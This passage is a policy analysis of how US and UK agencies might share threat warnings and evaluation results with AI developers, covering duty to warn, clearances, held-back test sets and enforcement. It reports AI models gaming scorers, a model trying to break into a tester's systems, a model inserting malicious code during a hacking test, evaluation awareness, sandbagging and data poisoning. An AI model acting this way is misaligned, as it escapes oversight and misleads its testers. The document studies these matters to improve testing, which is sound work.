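If attackers might be inside the developer's network, the NSA should not send the warning to a company email address. It could call a contact whose number it has checked in advance, or deliver the warning in person. The contact should confirm receipt, name the people who will see the warning and estimate when the fix will be ready.

The NSA should vary the prompts when it retests the model, since a hurried developer may block only the prompts it was sent. If the method still works after the promised date, the agency can offer technical help, contact the chief executive, or warn the hospitals to expect further attacks.

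### Urgent warnings and the duty to warn

When an attack may be only hours away, the agency should first send only a description of the attack method. It can add detail, warn other recipients and do most of the checking afterwards. It should not delay the warning to review the developer's conduct record, because the review would rarely change the decision to share unless a leak could do serious harm.

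ODNI's *Duty to Warn* (Intelligence Community Directive 191) requires US intelligence agencies to act on "credible and specific" information about an impending threat of intentional killing, serious bodily injury or kidnapping. They must warn the intended victim or the people responsible for protecting the victim. The duty extends to foreigners and to threats against buildings or places of business. It had existed in principle for decades before ODNI put it into a directive in 2015, according to FAS's *Intelligence Agencies Have a “Duty to Warn” Endangered Persons* (2015).

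The attacks on hospitals may trigger the duty to warn. An attack that shuts down an intensive care unit could cause injuries that carry a substantial risk of death, which is part of ODNI's definition of serious bodily injury. But the criminals presumably want money rather than deaths, and it is unclear whether they must intend the injuries for the duty to apply. If it applies, the NSA has to warn the hospitals. It probably doesn't have to warn the developer, which is not the intended victim and, on a natural reading, is not responsible for protecting the patients.

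An agency would owe a developer a warning if it knew that someone planned to bomb the developer's offices. As emptywheel's *How Does Duty to Warn Extend to Cyberattacks?* (2015) points out, the duty covers companies as well as people. But the threat must be to someone's life, body or liberty. Stealing a model's weights may enable great harm later, but the theft itself injures nobody, so this directive would not require an agency that knew of it to warn the developer.

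An agency may waive the duty to warn if the victim already knows of the threat, if there is no reasonable way to warn them, or if a warning would unduly endanger the agency's own people, sources or operations, or those of a foreign partner. It may also waive the duty for someone who is in danger only because they joined an insurgency or other armed conflict, and for anyone it reasonably believes to be a terrorist, a direct supporter of terrorists, an assassin, a drug trafficker or a participant in violent crime.

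The last few exceptions do depend on the victim's conduct, but they involve conduct far worse than reporting an incident late. ODNI gives the exceptions as examples, so an agency's own procedures may include others. A company's history of leaks could also matter indirectly, because it raises the chance that a warning would expose a source. Before withholding a warning to protect a source, though, an agency should check whether a tear line would remove the danger. If nothing else would protect the source, the agency can deliver the warning anonymously.

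Under the procedure, officials who are unsure whether a threat meets the threshold should inform the victim unless an exception applies. One senior officer confirms that the threat is credible and specific, and a different one decides on any waiver. The agency must record its reasons for not warning someone. It should normally consult the FBI before warning a person in the United States, but if time is too short, it may warn them first and notify the FBI within five days. A later statute requires the agency head to tell the FBI director immediately after such a warning, according to PolicyRisk. Victims cannot enforce these requirements in court.

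Much of this would work for AI developers. By default, an agency could warn any developer whose weights someone is about to steal, or whose model someone is using to endanger lives. Any decision to stay silent could require a second official's approval and written reasons. Those reasons would be especially useful when the government was publicly quarreling with the company, because an inspector could later compare them with the reasons given for other companies.

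Someone who learns of a plot to kill them can seldom do much harm with the knowledge, but a developer that learns a dangerous technique might leak it or train a model on it. A duty to warn developers would need an exception for information that is too dangerous in the developer's hands. An agency that didn't want to warn a developer could stretch this exception, so it should apply only when no tear line (a version with the sensitive details removed) would be safe enough to share.

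### How agencies treat victims of cyberattacks

The duty to warn covers few cyberattacks, but agencies often notify the victims anyway. CISA's playbook lists identifying and notifying victims among the steps the agency may take after learning of an attack, regardless of the victims' past conduct. In 2023, CISA sent ransomware warnings to organizations because their security was weak.

This practice is a good precedent for telling a developer about its own servers or model. It is a weaker precedent for sharing intelligence about hostile groups, because most notices to victims reveal little that is secret. Leaking a classified report may also endanger the people who supplied the information, whereas an organization that ignores a notice about its own server mostly endangers itself and its customers.

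CISA's playbook also has a narrow scope. It excludes "AI safety topics, such as risks to human life, health, property, or the environment", which companies are supposed to handle through their own procedures. The hospital case is hard to classify under this rule because the jailbreak and the attack code look like cybersecurity matters, but the danger to patients is what makes the case urgent. A report that a model was helping someone grow a pathogen would fall entirely outside the playbook, even though it might be more serious.

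The law has a similar gap. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures, so it covers information about AI only if that information fits one of those terms. Even this protection will end on December 11, 2026, unless Congress acts. The House has passed an extension through 2035 that would also require the government to stay able to share indicators in real time, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. If the law lapsed, the NSA could still warn the developer, but the developer's lawyers might be slower to let it share the attackers' prompts with the agency.

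### Clearances

A tear line doesn't help when the sensitive details are the useful part, as they often are with weapons. To see classified information, a company ordinarily needs a clearance, formally called an "entity eligibility determination". *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, in Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires, among other things, that the company "have a record of integrity and lawful conduct in its business dealings". The company must meet this condition both to get a clearance and to keep it.

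This is the clearest legal rule that makes a developer's record count, but it is vague. The section lists no disqualifying conduct and sets no period after which old misconduct stops mattering, so the security agency responsible for the clearance has to judge. The developer in the hospital case may have broken no law by hiding its agent's break-in, since reporting was voluntary. But hiding it from the company whose servers the agent had entered is hard to reconcile with integrity in business dealings. An official could reasonably decide either way, depending on how much weight they give the later repairs.

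Several other conditions could also disqualify a developer with a poor record. The company must not pose an unacceptable risk to national security. Its senior manager, its security officer and the official in charge of preventing insider threats must all hold clearances and must not be excluded from government contracts. The government can revoke the clearance if the company is unable or unwilling to protect classified information. This last provision applies more precisely to a developer that leaks than the one on integrity does.

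Some conditions for clearance are unrelated to conduct. The company must be organized under US law, located in the United States, and not under too much foreign ownership, control or influence. A French developer such as Mistral could not qualify directly, however good its conduct, and would have to rely on tear lines. A company also cannot apply for itself. A government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor it, and the company must need classified information for a contract or agreement.

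The sponsor requirement could cause trouble for the hypothetical developer, which lost a military contract last year after refusing to drop a limit on surveillance. If the company held its clearance only for that contract, the government could end the clearance as no longer needed, without finding any fault in the company's security. The NSA would then need a new agreement, perhaps a security partnership under NSPM-11, to give the company access to a classified warning. A political dispute can therefore cut a company off from classified intelligence even if no official judges its record.

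The company's employees also need their own clearances. The Code of Federal Regulations describes the test for individuals as a "whole person" judgment, in which officials weigh favorable and unfavorable information from the person's past and present. But a contractor's employee cannot see classified information until the company is eligible too, so the NSA could not brief two trustworthy engineers at a company judged too untrustworthy to be eligible. The government may, however, clear a company while excluding certain key managers from access, which would suit a company whose problem was one dishonest executive.

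The government can also grant a limited clearance for a single contract, agreement or circumstance. The sponsoring agency must explain why it has a compelling need and formally accept the risk. This seems to suit a developer with a mixed record that needs one classified briefing, but the company must still meet the other requirements, including the one on integrity.

The rules also forbid companies from using their clearance in advertising, which partly addresses the concern that official contact will make a careless developer look respectable.

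### A fusion center for classified threats

Clearances let a company receive secrets, but they don't provide a place to discuss them regularly. The AI Threat Fusion Center that Hersman proposed in July 2026 would provide one, with secure rooms, classified computers and a standing staff. The center would exchange reports and also use secret knowledge of threats to evaluate models. Hersman bases its proposed legal authority and oversight on those of the National Counterterrorism Center, which brings together terrorism intelligence from several agencies.

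She would start with biological threats, partly because government and the AI industry have no established channel for sharing information about them, whereas cybersecurity already has channels for unclassified warnings. CISA excludes risks to life and health, which supports her argument. Sharing with the wrong recipient would do the most damage in weapons cases, so a center that began with them would need strict admission rules from its first day.

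Hersman expects the center to clarify "who is eligible to receive sensitive dual-use information", but she leaves the standard open and does not propose a conduct test for developers. If the center used the ordinary clearance rules, its contractors would have to meet the integrity requirement. She also suggests borrowing company experts on temporary duty, and mentions a proposal for a reserve of vetted specialists who would become special government employees when needed. Officials might then clear an engineer as a government employee without having to clear the engineer's company. But the engineer would eventually return to that company and have to keep secrets from managers who might want them.

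Her plan does contain good tools for restricting a developer. She expects the number of cleared staff to stay small, and would add one-time briefings and compartments, which limit each person to the secrets they need. Officials could give a developer with a poor record the tear lines and an occasional briefing on a threat to its own model, while keeping it out of the daily exchange. The company would still get urgent help but would have much less information to leak.

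Refusing a developer would be harder. Hersman wants companies and the government to govern the center together, so that both benefit. Companies on the governing body might then vote on whether to admit a competitor, which they would have a commercial reason to keep out. They might also hesitate to expel a member for conduct they had engaged in themselves. It would be safer to let companies help set the rules but leave decisions about particular companies to government officials, with written reasons and a right of appeal.

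Hersman urged the government to begin work on such a center within NSPM-11's 120-day period for building partnerships. That period has now passed, and no agency appears to have announced one.

### An information sharing and analysis center

Many industries have an information sharing and analysis center, or ISAC, where companies exchange warnings about cyberattacks. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan called for one devoted to AI security, led by the Department of Homeland Security. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, described the center as the subject of an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date. According to Cybersecurity Dive, he said the administration wanted "to get that relationship right".

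CISA's position has since become less certain. Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that the agency was missing from public discussions of the task force, and experts warned that its absence could hurt work with critical infrastructure operators. On November 12 the task force discussed standards for how AI developers report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information, but it adopted no rule, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

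Banerjee and Aarne (2026) object in *AI Integrity* that the government's plan would serve critical industries that use AI but leave out the companies that develop it. They want a center for the companies that face attacks on AI development, including both developers and the operators of the data centers where developers train their models. Agencies would supply profiles of attackers, unpublished software flaws and alerts about operations in progress, and companies would supply incident reports and early signs of coordinated attacks.

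Their center would also cover attacks specific to machine learning, such as data poisoning, in which someone plants material that corrupts a model trained on it. They cite Anthropic research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to create a hidden weakness in models of several sizes, up to 13 billion parameters. A warning about poisoned documents is most useful before training begins, because the damage is hard to find afterwards. Withholding the warning from a careless developer would also put at risk the government agencies and businesses that later used the model.

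The members Banerjee and Aarne have in mind are the developers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and the data center owners Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. A company evidently qualifies by its importance to AI development, regardless of its conduct. xAI is on the list although it failed the Future of Life Institute's safety index. Including it is defensible because an attacker who compromised xAI's models could do harm whatever the company's safety grade.

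But with open membership, each added member is another possible source of leaks, and one unreliable member can make the others less willing to report their own incidents. Banerjee and Aarne do not explain how the center would restrict or expel a member.

The government may also be able to share this information without creating a new body. According to Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, a report published in August 2026 calls on the government to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector with CISA as its lead agency, which would open a range of federal services to developers. The clearance regulations have separate rules for companies in a classified critical infrastructure program under the Department of Homeland Security, so the designation might give developers another way to see classified information without a defense contract.

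Whichever body the government chooses could send urgent warnings to all developers, including suspended ones, about their own systems and models. Only members in good standing would see other companies' incident reports and the more sensitive intelligence. A suspended company would then have a reason to seek reinstatement, and the warnings would still help protect its users.

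## Returning evaluation results

Suppose the developer in the hospital case announces that it has fixed the jailbreak. CAISI tests the model with 200 requests for attack code, each disguised differently as ordinary software work, and the model complies with 80. Only the developer can repair the model, so CAISI has to tell it something. But most of what CAISI could say would also help the developer pass the next test without making the model any safer, and this developer has already protected a product launch by hiding a failure.

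### From a verdict to the whole test

CAISI could tell the developer only that its safeguards failed. The developer would then have a reason to delay a release and look for the flaw, but would not know where to look. It could hardly use this result to cheat unless CAISI let it keep submitting new versions until one passed.

Scores for each type of request are more useful. If 60 of 80 failures came from requests that split an attack into small parts, the engineers know to work on that weakness and can measure whether the next version does better. But they can also tune the model until the score improves, even if the weakness remains.

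CAISI could return a description of the weakness, such as that the model judges each request separately and misses attacks split across several requests. This is often the best thing to return, because it identifies a cause and applies to requests that CAISI never tried. The list of warning signs that the US nuclear agency gave Anthropic was such a description, and Anthropic could build a filter from it. A developer that wanted to cheat would have to write its own requests from the description and train the model to refuse them, which is close to fixing the weakness. It could also make the model refuse anything that mentions software testing, so CAISI should include some innocent requests in its next test.

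Reproducible examples are the exact requests, with the model's answers and the settings that produced them. Engineers can use them to confirm the flaw within minutes and to check that a patch stops it. But they can also train the model on those requests, or block their wording, without fixing the underlying flaw.

Finally, CAISI could give the developer the full test, including all 200 requests and the scoring rules. The developer could then run it every night and catch a relapse before release. But the developer could also train its model on every item, after which a good score would mean very little and CAISI would have to write a new test.

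The developer's record matters most when CAISI decides whether to share reproducible examples. CAISI can safely share a verdict with nearly any developer, but it should withhold part of the test from all of them, because even an honest company can accidentally let test items into its training data.

### What CAISI and AISI return and keep

CAISI has mostly published verdicts and scores. In its report on GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, CAISI gave a one-sentence overall assessment of the model's hacking ability above the detailed results. Beside those results, it noted that the developer had published none of its own on hacking.

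CAISI also keeps some tests private. When it evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, it published scores on nine benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). One was PortBench, a non-public test that CAISI built, in which a model rewrites a software tool in another programming language. CAISI promised to describe the test more fully.

DeepSeek's model trailed Anthropic's Opus 4.6 by more on a private test than on a public one. It scored 74% to Opus's 79% on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing real software problems, but 44% to 60% on PortBench, a private test of rewriting tools. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, its model was about level with American models that were two months old, but on CAISI's wider set it was level with one that was eight months old. These differences don't prove that DeepSeek trained on public tests, because rewriting a tool is a different skill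 from fixing a bug, and any company prefers to report the tests it does well on. CAISI had committed to its tests beforehand, so it could not have picked them to make DeepSeek look bad.

UK AISI's public reports are less specific about individual companies and describe trends across more than 30 systems. In one example given by the UK government, the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak (a general way around a model's safety rules) rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. The government also says that protection varies across companies and that AISI works with them to strengthen it. This tells readers roughly how strong the safeguards are without revealing how to break them.

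AISI also publishes some of its methods. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) explains how the institute gives a model work as a research assistant in a simulated AI company to check whether it would sabotage safety research. A developer can learn a good deal from the paper about how to run such a test, and a future model might too if the paper ends up in its training data.

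The most detailed exchange on record followed an accident in an AISI hacking test. In nine of 43 runs, Anthropic's Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) analyzes transcripts of the runs, the step-by-step records of what the model did. With transcripts, a company can look for the cause of a failure as well as its symptoms. On the same day as Anthropic's paper, AISI published its own investigation, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), which covers the model's attempt to insert malicious code into someone else's software. Because AISI also investigated, nobody had to rely on the company's account alone. CAISI would want a similar arrangement with the developer in the hospital case.

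Neither institute appears to have published a full account of what it returns in private.

### How developers adapt to tests

Developers have adapted to public tests in at least two ways, by choosing which results to show and by training on the questions.

On the website Chatbot Arena, people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The votes determine each model's score. Singh, Nan and colleagues (*The Leaderboard Illusion*, 2025) combined records of 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that the site let a few companies test many private versions of a model and publish only the best. They counted 27 private versions from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta released Llama 4.

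Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good, because some will be lucky. To show this, Singh and colleagues secretly entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models landed between them. The margins of error were about 20 points, so chance could easily explain the difference, but a company allowed to hide the lower score would have gained four places. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

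It is less clear how much a company gains from testing many versions. Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain but put it at about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Several of them worked at Cohere, a smaller developer with its own models on the site. However, their account of the practice doesn't depend on the simulation. The companies weren't breaking the site's rules.

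Training on similar questions also raises a model's test score. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's final training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test of similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model gained little on other tasks.

A model can also pass a test more directly, by having seen the answers. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined four public base models, which have not yet had the further training that turns a model into an assistant. Each model received a few solved examples and one test question, and was then left to keep writing. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often wrote out other questions from the same test, in order, with the answers. Across the runs it reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a well-known programming test, including a spelling mistake in one case, and 85% of a set of science questions. DeepSeek's base model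 reproduced 9% of the HumanEval problems and none of the science questions.

The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, counting every leaked item as wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first of the four models to last, while DeepSeek's fell by only 1.5 points. The correction is harsh, since ERNIE could probably have solved some of the leaked problems without having seen them. It also can't show that anyone at Baidu meant to cheat, because people copy popular tests all over the internet.

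Even hidden tests can leak. In one task from the same study, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had to harmonize a melody in the style of Bach. The task gave no vocal ranges, but when the researchers asked the model to list its instructions, its list included all four ranges that the hidden grading program checked. It would be hard to guess all four exactly. While solving tasks normally, the model stated what looked like hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. An automatic judge made those counts, so they may contain errors.

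Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, are less worried. They compared 47 public models on original test questions and reworded versions. No model moved more than three places in the rankings, apparently because most had memorized the tests to a similar degree. But most of these models date from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 period, long before ERNIE 5.5. Safety testers also care about more than rank, because if every model's safeguards are weaker than they look, the hospitals are in danger whichever model ranks first.

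### Holding back half the test

CAISI can protect its test against both kinds of adaptation by returning only part of it. Before telling the developer anything, CAISI randomly splits the 200 requests in half. It gives the developer the requests and the model's answers from one half and keeps the other half secret. The developer works on the model for two weeks, and then CAISI runs all 200 requests again.

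| | Failures before the repair | Failures after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| 100 disclosed requests | 40 | 5 |
| 100 held-back requests | 40 | 34 |
| All 200 | 80 | 39 |

If the developer had repaired the underlying weakness, failures on the held-back requests should also have fallen to about 5. They fell only from 40 to 34, and even that drop may be due to chance, since differences of that size often arise with 100 requests. The difference between 5 and 34 is far too large for chance. Total failures have fallen by more than half, but the combined rate of 19.5% is misleading because criminals will write their own requests. The best estimate of how often they will succeed is 34%, the failure rate on the held-back requests.

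The gap suggests that the developer mostly fixed the examples instead of the flaw, but it doesn't show why. The company may have trained on the disclosed requests to get a good result, but engineers in a hurry could have produced the same numbers honestly by building a filter around those requests. CAISI should ask what the developer changed before accusing anyone. Whatever the answer, it should now give the developer a better description of the weakness, because another batch of examples would probably lead to another narrow fix.

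CAISI has to make sure the two halves are equally hard. Here both started with 40 failures, which is good evidence that they are. Without that first measurement, a gap might mean only that the secret requests were harder. Xiao and Cheng found that rewording one benchmark lowered scores by about 21 percentage points even for models with no special exposure to it.

The held-back requests should also be newly written, not reworded versions of the disclosed ones. Xiao and Cheng examined models deliberately trained on reworded questions, and found that comparing the original questions with reworded ones did not expose the cheating, while comparing them with newly written questions did.

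Each retest reveals something about the held-back requests. Suppose the developer submits ten versions, each with a 34% chance of failing any one of 100 held-back requests. By luck alone, the best of the ten would show about 27 failures on average, and the developer could present that as progress. For Chatbot Arena, Singh and colleagues propose publishing every score permanently and limiting developers to, for example, three private versions at a time.

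Government testers have used stricter rules for fingerprint software. NIST's *Agreement to Participate in Friction Ridge Image and Features Technology Evaluation* allows a company to submit one version for each part of the test and requires it to wait at least 120 days after its test ends before entering again. The company never sees the test fingerprints, and NIST's practice set resembles them only in format. That wait would be far too long while criminals are attacking hospitals. CAISI could instead retest at once, return only a pass or fail on the held-back half, and write new requests after two or three attempts.

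It is also hard to keep requests secret from a company while testing its model, because a developer that runs the model on its own servers can record every request. Singh and colleagues note that companies that served their own models to Chatbot Arena could collect all the questions people asked them. CAISI avoided this with DeepSeek V4 Pro by running the model on computers it controlled, which was possible because the model is open-weight. With a closed model, CAISI needs either a copy of the weights or a promise that the developer will not keep the requests. A developer's record of keeping such promises therefore matters even if CAISI returns only a verdict.

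Keeping a test secret doesn't stop a model from passing it without the skill it is meant to measure. CAISI keeps a partly private version of a test in which a model must break into a server through a particular software flaw, and it found that several models had fooled the scoring system without using the flaw. GPT-4o, for instance, sent the server endless random data until the server stopped responding. On another test, GPT-5 searched the internet for published solutions and copied the answer. UK AISI describes a worse case, in which a setup error had made a hacking task impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own testing systems, though no information leaked. A tester that returned the scores from such runs without reading the transcripts would mislead the developer about what its model can do.

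### Volkswagen's defeat device

Car regulators had to deal with large-scale test gaming in 2015. CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* describes software in Volkswagen's diesel cars that detected official emissions tests and turned the full pollution controls on only during them. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen could design cars to detect the standard test because it was predictable.

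On September 25, 2015, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told car manufacturers to expect tests beyond the standard ones (Bunker, 2015, *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing*). It might check cars for a defeat device, the legal term for software like Volkswagen's, under any driving conditions that could "reasonably be expected to be encountered in normal operation and use." The agency warned that this could take extra time and add miles to the test cars, but it did not describe the tests.

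News reports included details that were not in the letter. *EPA to change diesel tests to thwart VW-like cheating* (Daly and Krisher, 2015) reported that the agency would add on-road testing. *Volkswagen epa emissions scandal stepping up testing* reported that the agency said it would not tell carmakers what the tests were because they "don't need to know". Bunker's letter doesn't mention road testing or say that the tests are secret.

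The EPA kept its standard test, so manufacturers still knew what they had to achieve, and added tests that a dishonest manufacturer could not prepare for. It also applied the change to everyone, although it was responding to what one manufacturer had allegedly done. In testimony to Congress, EPA (2015) said that the letter had gone to all manufacturers. An AI tester could similarly disclose some requests to every developer and withhold the rest, which would avoid an argument about who deserved suspicion.

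But the EPA had powers that CAISI lacks. Bunker cited existing regulations that let the agency test any vehicle and require manufacturers to supply cars from production, and no company could sell a car in the United States without an EPA certificate. An AI developer that dislikes unpredictable tests can stop volunteering for testing. An AI model may also learn to recognize a test without anybody intending it, whereas somebody at Volkswagen had to write the software that did so.

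### Models that recognize a test

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends.

A good result from such a model mainly shows how it behaves when it suspects a test. Suppose it behaves well in all 200 scenarios of an alignment test. Taken at face value, this would mean the model is unlikely to misbehave more than about 1.5% of the time. But at AISI's rate, the model would suspect a test in all but eight of the scenarios. A model that misbehaved 31% of the time when it suspected nothing would behave well in all eight about once in 20 tries. The other 192 scenarios still provide some evidence, since considering that something may be a test is weaker than believing it, and the model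 may behave the same way whether or not it suspects a test.

Nobody knows whether a model that suspects it is being tested will usually look more or less dangerous as a result. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, describes how a model could look less dangerous by deliberately doing badly in a test of its abilities or by acting more cooperative than it is. But OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that reasoned a lot about being tested respected warnings less often in tests than in comparable real use. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still useful for comparing models.

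Anthropic has looked inside Mythos 5.2 for signs that the model suspects it is being tested. In 43% of audit transcripts, its investigators linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model's behavior better or worse, or by how much.

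This gives a tester another reason to be careful about what it returns. If AISI tells a developer which details revealed that a scenario was a test, the developer can help build more realistic scenarios. It could also train the model to stop mentioning its suspicions, which would make the next result look more trustworthy without being so. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that outside testers need access to a model's internal workings to detect awareness that the model doesn't put into words. A developer would have to trust the tester a good deal to allow this, and one with something to hide would probably refuse.

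None of this affects the hospital test very much, because test awareness mostly makes good results less reliable. If the model writes working attack code for 34 of 100 requests, it can write attack code, whether or not it detected the test.

### When the developer does not act

If the developer receives the results, promises a fix and does nothing for a month, CAISI can't order a repair, but it can publish the results. Customers could then switch to another model, hospitals could prepare for attacks, and other agencies would know to ask questions.

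CAISI should publish less than it told the developer. The public needs the verdict, the kind of harm and perhaps the score. CAISI should keep the reproducible examples private, because anyone could use them to attack a model that is still broken. Criminals can learn even from a bare verdict that there is a weakness to look for. That does little harm in the hospital case, because one group is already exploiting the weakness, but it might do a great deal if the flaw let people obtain help with a pathogen. In that case, CAISI could brief large customers and other agencies privately instead of publishing the verdict.

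Publication works better when everyone knows the rule beforehand. Under NIST's fingerprint agreement, the government will publish all results under the company's name, and a company can withdraw without leaving a public trace only until NIST receives its software. NIST has adopted a similar policy for AI. In July 2026 it launched AI Technology Evaluation, which tests volunteers' models on unseen data. According to the *AITE Overview*, NIST posts the results of every submitted system and names the organization that submitted it. The program's first three tests cover quantum devices, human genetics and emergencies caught on camera, so a bad result would be less embarrassing than one about attacks on hospitals.

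A developer that expects an unflattering result might refuse to take part under such a rule. CAISI could soften the rule by promising to publish nothing if the company fixes a serious flaw by an agreed date and the held-back requests confirm the repair. This would give the company a reason to volunteer and to fix the flaw. For now, the threat of publication would not be very convincing, because CAISI has stopped publishing its safety reports.

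### Advertising and competitors' results

A developer that passes an evaluation may want to tell its customers. *Use of results or reports*, a regulation in the eCFR on NIST's calibrations and tests, limits a result to the item NIST tested, at the time of the test. It also bars anyone from using a result in advertising to suggest that NIST approves of a product. CAISI is part of NIST, so the regulation arguably covers its work, though it was evidently written with measuring instruments in mind. The limit to one item at one time suits AI models well, because a developer may change its model a week after passing, and the new version may fail.

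NIST's programs differ in what else they allow. A company in the fingerprint test may use its results for its own purposes if it adds a sentence saying they are not a government endorsement. NIST's generative AI challenges have stricter rules: participants may talk about their own results but may not use NIST's name in advertising or boast about their rank. NIST's *TREC Statement on Product Testing and Advertising* allows the organizers of its long-running search technology tests to bar companies that break the advertising rules from future rounds. Exclusion would be an awkward penalty for CAISI because the public would lose the benefit of testing a model that people still use. CAISI could instead publish a correction that includes the scores the company left out.

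A company might also advertise a competitor's failure. The rules for the generative AI challenges forbid participants to name each other in promotional comparisons without written permission from both NIST and the team they name. CAISI could adopt the same rule for anything it publishes, but it should treat ability scores and safeguard scores differently. Its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro also gave named results for OpenAI and Anthropic models, and revealing which model is better at rewriting software tools seems unlikely to do much harm. But a table showing whose safeguards fail most often would help criminals choose which model to use.

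CAISI can give each developer its own safeguard results and say nothing about the others. It could also give an industry average to show a developer how it compares, but an average can reveal individual scores when the industry is small. With only two developers in a test, either could work out the other's score from its own and the average. With five, four could work out the fifth's by sharing their scores.

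## Setting terms and enforcing them

An agency that doubts the developer's word needs terms it can check and something the developer would lose by breaking them, not just a label on the hospital warning.

### The terms and how they fail

The NSA could start by naming the people who may read the warning, so that investigators know whom to question after a leak. But the list goes out of date as staff change jobs, and if it names only two people, they cannot fix the model alone. If adding a colleague takes a week of paperwork, they will forward the warning without permission. The agency could instead let them add colleagues themselves, as long as they record each addition.

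An access log records who opened a document and when. If the company keeps the log, a dishonest manager can alter it. The NSA could keep the warning on its own server and log every visit, but engineers have to copy the prompts into their testing tools, and the log would not record who uses those copies.

The agency can make leaks easier to trace by giving each recipient a copy with slightly different wording. Two alternatives at each of five places give 32 different copies. A leaker can defeat this method by paraphrasing, or by comparing two copies and rewriting the passages that differ. A stolen copy also points to the person it was stolen from, who may have done nothing wrong.

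Marks may also show that a company has trained a model on the material. Models sometimes reproduce their training text, as some did with benchmark questions. The NSA could put an odd invented phrase in each developer's copy and later check whether the developer's model completes it. A match would suggest that the model was trained on the text, but a failure to match would prove little, because the company might have trained on a reworded version.

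Limits on use are harder to enforce. The developer is allowed to train its safeguards on the attackers' prompts but not to use them to make the model more capable in general, and a single training run could do both. The NSA could ask which datasets include the prompts and which models were trained on them, but it would largely have to rely on the company's answer. A matching phrase would be much clearer evidence of a breach if it came from a weapons file that nobody is allowed to train on.

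An agency should specify the security measures that matter for the item it is sharing, because a developer's promise to "meet recognized standards" would leave gaps. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organization RAND, compared 126 measures for protecting model weights with existing standards. Several measures had no formal standard, including limits on how fast data can leave a system.

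The terms might require the company to report a leak or misuse within 72 hours of discovering it. For a company that never looks for leaks, that deadline would never begin. Mitch and colleagues suggest adding quarterly reports on minor incidents and on how quickly the company detects and responds to them. A large company that reported no intrusion attempts in a quarter would probably have a monitoring problem.

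A developer proves it has fixed a flaw by having its model pass a test on requests the developer has not seen. The flaw may return in a later version, so the agency should repeat the test after major updates.

Outside auditors can check the company's security and logs, but they may miss a lot. Mitch and colleagues describe evaluations of the scanning tools used to check security in the payment card industry. Some tools did not consistently find known flaws, and some companies received certificates despite serious weaknesses. In AI, federal agencies recommended independent external audits in October 2026, but critics say Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a small group of nonprofits and private research organizations (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). Auditors could also leak the shared information if they read it,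 but in most cases they can check how the company handled a document without reading it.

If an agency attached every term to every item, small developers might refuse the information. General security advice needs no terms. For the hospital warning, the NSA could require named recipients, a limit on use, a report within 72 hours of any loss, and a retest. A classified weapons study would justify all the terms.

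### Four ways to enforce security rules

Mitch and colleagues studied seven American security regimes, in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and used them to design three compliance regimes for AI developers. They also describe a fourth approach, voluntary collaboration. Their proposals cover a company's security as a whole, but an agency could use the same methods to enforce the terms on which it shares information.

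| Approach | Developers covered | Main sanctions | Rating for security and for likely compliance, by Mitch and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | All developers of high-risk models | Fines, a halt to training or deployment, public disclosure | High |
| Authorization for federal use | Developers whose models federal agencies use | Suspension or loss of authorization | Medium |
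| Industry certification | Companies that join a consortium | Suspension or loss of certification, public disclosure | Medium-low |
| Voluntary collaboration | Companies that choose to work with the government | None | Low |

The ratings are judgments. Mitch and colleagues had too little public data on companies' actual security to say which kind of regime works best.

Government-enforced standards are the only option that would bind even a developer that didn't want government business. Congress would have to pass a law giving a successor to CAISI the power to inspect and penalize companies. Late incident reporting could bring a fine of $100,000 to $500,000, and willful negligence could bring a fine of $10 million or more plus daily penalties. In the hospital case, a regulator could argue for the higher penalty because the developer deliberately hid the break-in.

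Authorization would be quicker to introduce because the White House could require it through purchasing rules. An independent assessor would test the company, and the authorization might last two years. Requiring authorization would give the government some power over the developer if civilian agencies still bought its models, but little if the developer had no federal customers.

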